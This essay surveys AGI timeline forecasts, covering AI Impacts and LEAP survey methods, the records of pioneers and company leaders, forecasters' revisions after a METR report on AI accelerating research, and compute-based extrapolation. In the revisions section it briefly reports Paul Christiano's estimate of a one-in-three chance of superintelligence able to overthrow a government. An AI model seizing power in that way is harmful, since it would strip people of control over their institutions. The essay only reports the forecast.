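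Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few respondents typed in enormous numbers. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question put a 50% chance of full automation 70 years away, but the mean answer was about 784,000 years. Some statisticians prefer to average odds, using a geometric mean, because this gives more weight to very small probabilities. That method fails here because many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such curve determines the result. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean of the probabilities behaves roughly as the geometric mean of odds would if every answer below 10% counted as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. This is a serious loss of information for anyone interested in the near future, because the ordinary mean is almost the same whether a sceptic says 1% or 0.1%.

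Adamczewski's preferred summary takes the median and merges the questions about HLMI and full automation, on the grounds that both concern human-level performance.

| Calculation from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

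The published date for full automation is 2116, slightly later than in Adamczewski's recalculation. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. There may be no correct choice between the two. Still, merging the questions and using the median would move the survey's "20% chance by 2031" by 17 years.

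No single curve describes the respondents well. On the merged question, the middle half gave chances of automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so almost nobody holds a view close to the average, which falls around the middle. Researchers seem to underestimate this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

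### Every task, or every job

The gap between HLMI and full automation, which is about seventy years in the 2023 results, appeared in the earlier surveys too.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than humans, including AI research, for several generations before every job can be automated. Probably hardly anyone believes this. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different participants answered the question about AI outperforming humans and the one about automating every job, so no individual had to reconcile the two dates.

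Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about full automation had to start by estimating when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Considering particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would use the machines, although the question told them to ignore this. Sarma and colleagues make this last mistake when they explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment.

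Whichever explanation is right, respondents can't hold their answers very firmly. A person who had worked out when AI will outdo humans at everything would give about the same date under either wording. It seems more likely that most respondents form a view on the spot, and that the wording affects what comes to mind. Adamczewski found that press coverage has mostly reported the HLMI date, which has hidden the problem. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about full automation.

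Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the questions stayed almost identical and any effect of wording should largely cancel out. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full-automation date moved 28 years later, so it is hard to say whether researchers had become more or less optimistic. The change between 2022 and 2023 is much clearer. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date 48 years earlier, and both differences were statistically significant among respondents given the fixed-probabilities questions. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 sample. Researchers had evidently changed their minds between these two surveys, when ChatGPT was released, rather than simply keeping HLMI a fixed number of years away.

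AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The full title of the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarizes the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one estimate moved later, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, compared with about 2050 in the 2023 survey. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

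### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to the same people every month. The panel combines AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders with *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Members of the public also answer the questions. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presents it as a way to find out what these groups believe about AI and why.

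The Forecasting Research Institute asked in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. This definition is less demanding than HLMI, which includes physical work and must be cheaper than people. A footnote to the results describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a different and probably harder test.

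The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. *If* it does, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the condition. To remove it, multiply each of these chances by 0.8:

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, if before 2100)

The unconditional chance of AGI is then 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if probability builds up evenly between 2050 and 2065, the unconditional median is about 2057. The calculation is rough, since the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. But the condition alone makes the median about seven years earlier. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before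 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional chance by that year is 40%.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track changes in individuals' views. The eighth wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Panelists answered using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

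Many individual answers moved up or down in ways these averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. AI didn't become less capable in those nine months, so some of the movement probably comes from people answering the same question differently on different days. The change is also in expectations about AI's impact, not the date of AGI, and experts' answers on the two don't quite match. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their median answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They may think that AI short of AGI could matter as much as agriculture did. Part of the difference may also arise because a few high probabilities raise an average more than a median.

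### A share of the vote is not a probability

A question in LEAP's first wave caused a dispute over what the answers meant. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

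Readers objected that the share of experts expected to judge progress rapid is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid, should answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will, should give the same answer.

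To convert the 23% share into a probability of rapid progress, a reader needs to know how panelists would vote if progress were rapid and how they would vote if it weren't. Suppose 85% would choose the rapid scenario in the first case and 10% in the second. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the expected share is 0.85p + 0.10(1 − p). Setting this equal to 23% gives p = 17%. If the two percentages were instead 60% and 5%, the same share would give p = 33%. The institute never asked for these percentages, so nobody can calculate the probability from the published answers.

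The institute chose this format because nobody can measure whether progress was "rapid", but the panel can vote on it in 2030, which lets the institute score the predictions and reward accurate ones. After the criticism, it changed the wording in its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The eighth wave's question about AGI also depends on a vote, but it avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. A forecaster can therefore treat the 80% as a probability, though only of a majority opinion.

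### Who answers, and how carefully

The most common objection to the AI Impacts surveys is the 15% response rate. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Few can therefore have quit because a question about extinction annoyed them. The response rate was also fairly normal, since surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%.

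Much of this defence concerns estimates of risk, but there is some evidence about dates too. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, and they were only 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general. The survey's date is therefore somewhat later than the field as a whole expects. But even if these people made up half of the respondents, giving them their proper weight would make the date only about a year earlier, whereas the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities moves it by 17 years.

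The lack of thought behind each answer is more worrying. AI Impacts asks dozens of difficult questions in its surveys, and in 2022 it told respondents to "just give us your current best guesses". The answers are often suspiciously round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. LEAP panelists don't always take much longer over their answers, and Todd, a panelist, describes his own forecasts as rushed.

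AI Impacts concedes that these estimates are rough and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. It argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated guess. This is fair, but surveying more people can't correct an error that a question's wording produces in all of them. A survey ten times as large would still produce one date for tasks and another for occupations. AI Impacts deserves credit for asking each question in more than one way, since most surveys use a single wording, which hides the problem. The practical answer is to quote a range that covers all the wordings.

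Some of the survey's other answers support the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating linearly gives a median of 19 more years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation. But this may show only that people think of HLMI as an extension of their own field. A researcher who correctly predicts progress in image recognition could still be badly wrong about surgery.

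Nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, and superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on elections, wars and other questions that resolve within a year or so. Most shorter-term forecasts about AI underestimated the pace of progress, and people's accuracy on them seems only loosely connected to their AGI dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as accurately as people who expected it later. A good benchmark forecast is therefore little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe.

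### What the surveys imply about the next two years

A curve fitted to the AI Impacts surveys gives a probability for the next two years, but that probability depends more on the choice of curve than on the respondents' answers. In the fixed-years version, nobody gives a probability for any date less than ten years away. In the other version, the median respondent gives a 10% chance within five years. The gamma curve fitted earlier to the median answers implies a chance of about 3% within two years, but other curves through the same three points could put it almost anywhere between zero and 10%.

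Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible, from folding laundry to replicating a machine learning paper. They had also asked about 32 of these tasks in 2022. Between the two surveys, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Some of this difference is expected, because a task that is already close can't come forward by 13 years. Even so, a forecaster who reads that researchers now expect HLMI a decade sooner should probably move her expectations for individual tasks by months rather than years.

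She would do better to use the task forecasts themselves. In 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that listeners can't distinguish from a popular musician's new work. She can use the website forecast without working out how HLMI relates to building websites. She does have to read the definition, because the survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, get AI to do it in less than a year. A task that becomes feasible in 2028 might not work in any product until 2029, or might never do so if no laboratory pursues it.

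LEAP's short-range questions are more precise. In the eighth wave, panelists predicted when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The two groups' median dates for AGI are close, at 2050 and 2047, but the experts expected to wait about twice as long as the superforecasters for this milestone. Comparing AGI dates would not reveal that disagreement, which matters a great deal to someone planning software work in 2028.

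Framing probably affects short-range questions as well. If asking about fixed years doubled the estimated time to a milestone, as it did for HLMI, an estimate of three years would become six, which is a large error for a two-year forecast. But short-range questions resolve soon enough for a reader to measure the error and correct for it. Experts in the eighth wave expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. When the panel next predicts time horizons, the reader can raise its median before using it, but she has no comparable result for correcting an AGI date of 2050.

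## Predictions by AI pioneers and company leaders

Famous scientists and the heads of AI companies choose the wording and dates of their predictions and put their reputations behind them, while survey respondents answer other people's questions, often in a hurry. The scientists' and executives' predictions are also the ones a forecaster is most likely to see in the news.

### The pioneers' record

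The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a website that lists failed and still-open forecasts, including most of the well-known early ones. The table adds Kurzweil's dates from *The Singularity Is Near*.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late |
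| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be capable of any work a man can do | No such machine by 1985 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will more probably than not exist within the twentieth century | No such machine by 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Unsolved thirty years later |
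| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years | No such machine by 1978 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities by around 2010 | No such computer by 2010 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, singularity in 2045 | Open |

Simon and Newell were right that a computer would become chess champion, but it took 39 years instead of ten. If Simon's 1965 prediction about human work were late by the same factor, it would come true in 2043, though one case is far too little to base a correction on. Good's prediction is harder to judge. The archive lists it as falsified, but Good claimed only that the machine was more likely than not, and somebody who gives such events a 60% chance should expect 40% of them not to happen. Minsky's 1970 prediction, the most extreme in the table, comes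 from a magazine article that Minsky later said had misquoted him. Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, on which he has a bet, is not yet due. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates it as on track.

These could be unusually bad examples, since people remember spectacular failures. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to avoid this problem in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) by using 257 predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. Over a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and then-current predictions looked much like those that had already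 failed.

According to the Maes-Garreau law, a popular explanation, people predict that AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. AI Impacts later corrected errors in the same collection and also found almost no relation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. However, it disputed the finding about experts, because researchers working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than most outsiders. People who volunteered a prediction in public also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than people who answered surveys. This would be expected if people who think AI is close are more eager to talk about it, so a collection of public predictions will lean early even when everyone in it is honest.

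These failures don't show that today's predictions will fail too. Until AGI exists, every prediction of it whose deadline has passed must have failed. The list of failures would look the same in 2026 whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2100, so it can't help anyone choose between those dates. The archive also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out predictions that came true.

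The old failed predictions show that eminent and confident people could be badly wrong about when AGI would arrive. That is a reason to give predictions of early arrival little weight, but not to expect AGI later. Expecting it later would make sense only if predictions of early arrival were less common when AGI was near.

Today's leaders also predict much shorter waits than the typical forecaster in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Such short forecasts can be wrong, as Minsky's reported prediction of three to eight years was, but they can be checked soon.

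### Motives and access

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that the heads of three leading AI companies sounded confident about AGI in early 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company knew how to build it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years.

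A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* objected that company heads are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines because they are competing for investment. The reader compared relying on them to judge AI to relying on tobacco executives to judge the safety of tobacco. Anthropic, for example, was about to sell shares to the public in November 2026. As invertedpassion pointed out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), this gave the company a reason to make its progress look as if it was accelerating. Short timelines may also help with recruitment, since many engineers would rather join a company that is about to build AGI than one thirty years away from it. They can also influence policy. Anthropic included its prediction in recommendations it sent to the White House in March 2025.

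These motives make leaders' statements weaker evidence, but leaders also see systems that nobody outside the company has used. Outsiders got a rare chance to check leaders' accounts in November 2026, when METR reported on a long investigation inside Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes METR's main result as finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

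That is a point in the leaders' favour, but the check was incomplete. METR had to redact the majority of the evidence it found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although METR has less to gain than Anthropic from an early date. The report also covers only how fast research was moving in 2026, not how much work remains before AGI.

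By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent predictions and marked four of them as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The 20% success rate is less damning than it looks, because the ledger deliberately picks the most high-profile predictions and the rate depends heavily on how it marks them. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training as radiologists. The ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes Hinton's career advice, but it is a poor measure of whether software reads scans better than radiologists do.

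### Ninety per cent of code

Amodei's best-known prediction had an unusually short deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all code within a year.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt said that, as he understood it, the prediction hadn't come true, although he called the situation somewhat complicated. The review *2025 in AI predictions* also concludes that Amodei was probably wrong, but says the true figure may have been high. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed.

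Anthropic reached the figure in its own work a year after the deadline. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. AI had already written over 80% of the company's approved code by May. If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic probably passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction, which had allowed three to six months.

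Amodei spoke of code in general, so how late his prediction was depends on whose code he meant. If he meant code at companies like his own, he was about a year late. If he meant all code worldwide, a figure for Anthropic alone can't show that the prediction has come true even now, because its engineers have early access to the best models and strong reasons to use them.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to productivity. Greenblatt points out that when AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's committed code, employees put their speedup at only 20 to 40%. An engineer may use the time saved on typing to check what the AI wrote, and a lot of generated code is for scripts that run only once. So a manager who believed Amodei in March 2025 and planned to need far fewer programmers by that autumn would have made an expensive mistake. But for a forecaster guessing Anthropic's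 share of AI-written code two years ahead, 90% would have been a good answer.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's larger prediction hasn't reached its deadline. In its recommendations to the White House, the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei describes it as able to work independently for weeks, use a computer as a remote worker would, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

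Greenblatt translated this into testable claims. Powerful AI should be able to do all or nearly all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote work of any given laboratory in most sciences, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by July 2027, he would consider the prediction clearly false. Anthropic never gave a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

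Because Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, Greenblatt worked backwards from an arrival date of March 2027. He compressed the AI 2027 scenario's timeline to 60% of its length, which gave the following milestones for work inside an AI company.

| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast |
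| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research and development |

It is hard to tell whether AI companies reached the September milestone. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast in October, well above the fivefold speedup the milestone required. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks such answers are implausible. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its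 researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

Task length gives a clearer answer for OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on real work inside both companies. The original AI 2027 scenario implied tasks more than 100 times as long as those that AI was completing there with 80% success. Greenblatt's milestones come from a compressed version of that scenario, so progress at both companies probably fell far short of them. Anthropic's own figures also look too low to meet the milestones. The company estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work in August, which leaves much to automate by February.

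Greenblatt mainly argued that powerful AI by early 2027 would require progress far above the trend in METR's time horizons. That trend implied that AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Todd notes that AI reached that level in April, so progress was faster than the trend Greenblatt used, but apparently still too slow to meet Anthropic's date. A forecast between Anthropic's and Greenblatt's would have done better than either.

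### Doubling the deadline, or tripling it

Todd concludes from the past 18 months that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders expected something within six months, someone who assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". If this holds generally, forecasters can use it as a simple rule for correcting leaders' dates.

Amodei's coding prediction barely fits Todd's range. It took up to three times as long as his outer deadline of six months before AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, and three times is the most the range allows. Measured against his earlier figure of three months, it took up to six times as long.

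The rule becomes ambiguous for longer predictions. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in about two years. If the actual wait is one to three times what leaders predict, it should arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. If their predictions run up to a year early, regardless of the predicted wait, it should arrive by early 2028. Both versions fit Todd's estimate equally well, because going from six months to 18 both triples the wait and adds a year. For someone forecasting the next two years, the first version leaves the outcome very uncertain, while the second makes it nearly certain.

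The upper limit may also be too low, because Todd looked at only 18 months of progress, which is too short to observe a two-year delay. Predictions that had not come true by the end of that period may take much longer, which would raise the estimate. Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human, for example, was still unfulfilled well after its deadline. AI also improved unusually fast during those 18 months, and the same leaders' predictions could be much less accurate in a slower period.

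Still, the rule is a reasonable starting point for predictions about a specific ability with a deadline less than a year away. If a company head says in December 2026 that AI will do something by June 2027, the forecaster might take December 2027 as her median and put perhaps a fifth of her probability on dates after mid-2028. She shouldn't use the rule to derive her own date for AGI from a leader's.

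### Speaking against one's interest

Statements that go against the speaker's interests should be more credible than ones that help to sell shares. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that AI will soon automate AI research from end to end, and called this "a reluctant view". But a speaker gives up nothing by expressing reluctance. Clark had also confirmed in September 2025, according to Redwood Research, that Anthropic still held something like its early-2027 prediction. His essay is worth reading for its arguments, but his continued belief adds little new evidence.

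In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Import AI reported about 1,337 signatories. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. People rarely ask for the means to slow down their own industry, and many of the signatories own shares that a slowdown could hurt.

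However, the statement makes only a modest claim about timelines and gives no date. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Investors might welcome that claim. The tools would also apply to every company, so no signatory was asking their employer to fall behind its rivals. The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence about when anything will happen. The signatures also do not amount to over a thousand separate judgements, because the signatories work at a handful of companies and endorsed the same text.

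In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when predicted. He suspects that most of the recent alarm comes from watching thousands of AI agents at work, but admits that the labs may have seen unpublished breakthroughs.

Some of the personal comments beside the statement are more useful than the statement itself. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, described the recent pace as "a shock". Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Both compared what happened with what they had expected, whereas someone who simply repeats that AGI is near does not. If Chan keeps underestimating progress, a reader could reasonably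 adjust her next prediction to an earlier date.

### When somebody changes their mind

A person who predicted AGI soon last year will almost certainly predict it again this year, whether progress was fast or slow, so repeating the prediction is very weak evidence. A change of mind is less likely to happen without a reason. It is most informative when the person had written down the earlier view in numbers, had something to lose by abandoning it, and can explain why they changed it.

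Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, meets all these conditions. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Readers can see exactly which result changed her mind and decide how much weight to give it.

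The METR report on Anthropic then prompted many revisions in November, with headlines such as Defense One's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even his forecast had put less than 4% on AI speeding up progress as much as METR's findings imply.
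- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described himself in December 2025 as "moderately bearish in the short term", in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030, as Patel explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.
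- Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards shorter timelines.

Patel's revision is probably the most informative of these, because it contradicted a position he had defended publicly and rested partly on separate evidence. Kokotajlo already expected AI to advance very quickly, so he needed less evidence to change his forecast, although the 4% figure shows that the result surprised him too. The researcher Paul Christiano also gave alarming new predictions that month. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year.

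However, most of these people were reacting to the same report, so a forecaster should count it only once. She might still learn something from the METR staff who saw the redacted evidence. Cotra hadn't seen it, and as far as anyone has said, neither had most of the others who revised their dates.

Some of the revisions may also have been overdue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that many people were catching up, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. If so, seeing many revisions in a single month exaggerates how much new evidence appeared that month, and forecasters who had been paying attention should revise their forecasts less than others.

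Changes of mind in the other direction deserve the same attention. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but changed his mind within weeks. He argued that Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration that others credited to AI. He also found people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both ways. Its previous large revision was towards later dates, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that superintelligence might arrive closer to 2034. When a careful group moves its dates years later and then earlier again within twelve months, its latest date shouldn't carry much more weight than the one before.

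Ege Erdil, who had argued for timelines of several decades, debated Kokotajlo late that November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Yet by the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. A forecaster interested in 2027 can use those two predictions without deciding whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right about an intelligence explosion.

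## Extrapolating from computing power

Forecasts based on computing power are easier to check than a date from a famous researcher, whose reasoning is mostly unstated. Forecasters estimate how much computation it will take to train a transformative AI and how fast the available computation is growing, then predict that the AI will arrive when enough is available. A reader who disagrees with one input can change it and see how far the date moves. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from models of this kind now fall in the 2030s.

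### From operations to a date

Developers count training computation, or *compute*, in arithmetic operations. To project it, a modeller multiplies the number of operations a dollar buys by the number of dollars a developer will spend on its largest training run. The modeller then adjusts for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, a run of 10²⁶ operations achieves as much as 2 × 10²⁶ operations would with the old method, and the larger figure is the run's *effective compute*. Finally, the modeller chooses an amount of effective compute that should be enough for transformative AI and finds the year when the projection reaches it.

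Suppose that each year hardware multiplies effective compute by h, spending by s and algorithms by a. If the requirement turns out to be k times larger than expected, the date moves back by

log k / (log h + log s + log a) years

For example, suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 10²⁶ operations, and 10³⁰ operations with 2026 algorithms would be enough for transformative AI. The table shows the date this would be reached under three sets of assumed growth rates, and how much later it would be if the requirement were 10³¹ operations.

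| Assumed yearly growth | Effective compute grows by | Date for 10³⁰ | Delay if ten times more is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1.32×, spending 1.41×, algorithms 1.32× | 2.5× a year | Early 2037 | 2.6 years |
| The same, but spending stops growing | 1.7× a year | Mid-2043 | 4.2 years |
| Hardware 1.32×, spending 1.41×, algorithms 6× | 11× a year | Late 2030 | 11 months |

In the first row, a tenfold mistake about the requirement shifts the date by less than three years. A mistake about algorithms matters more here, since replacing the growth rate in the first row with the one in the third brings the date forward by more than six years. The formula also treats the three rates as independent, but researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If spending stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, and the delay would be longer than in the second row.

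### Brains, genomes and evolution

The hardest input to estimate is how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, because nobody has trained one. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it in a draft report released in September 2020 by using amounts of computation in biology that might be comparable, which she called *biological anchors*. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it.

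| Anchor | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to about age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized model that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
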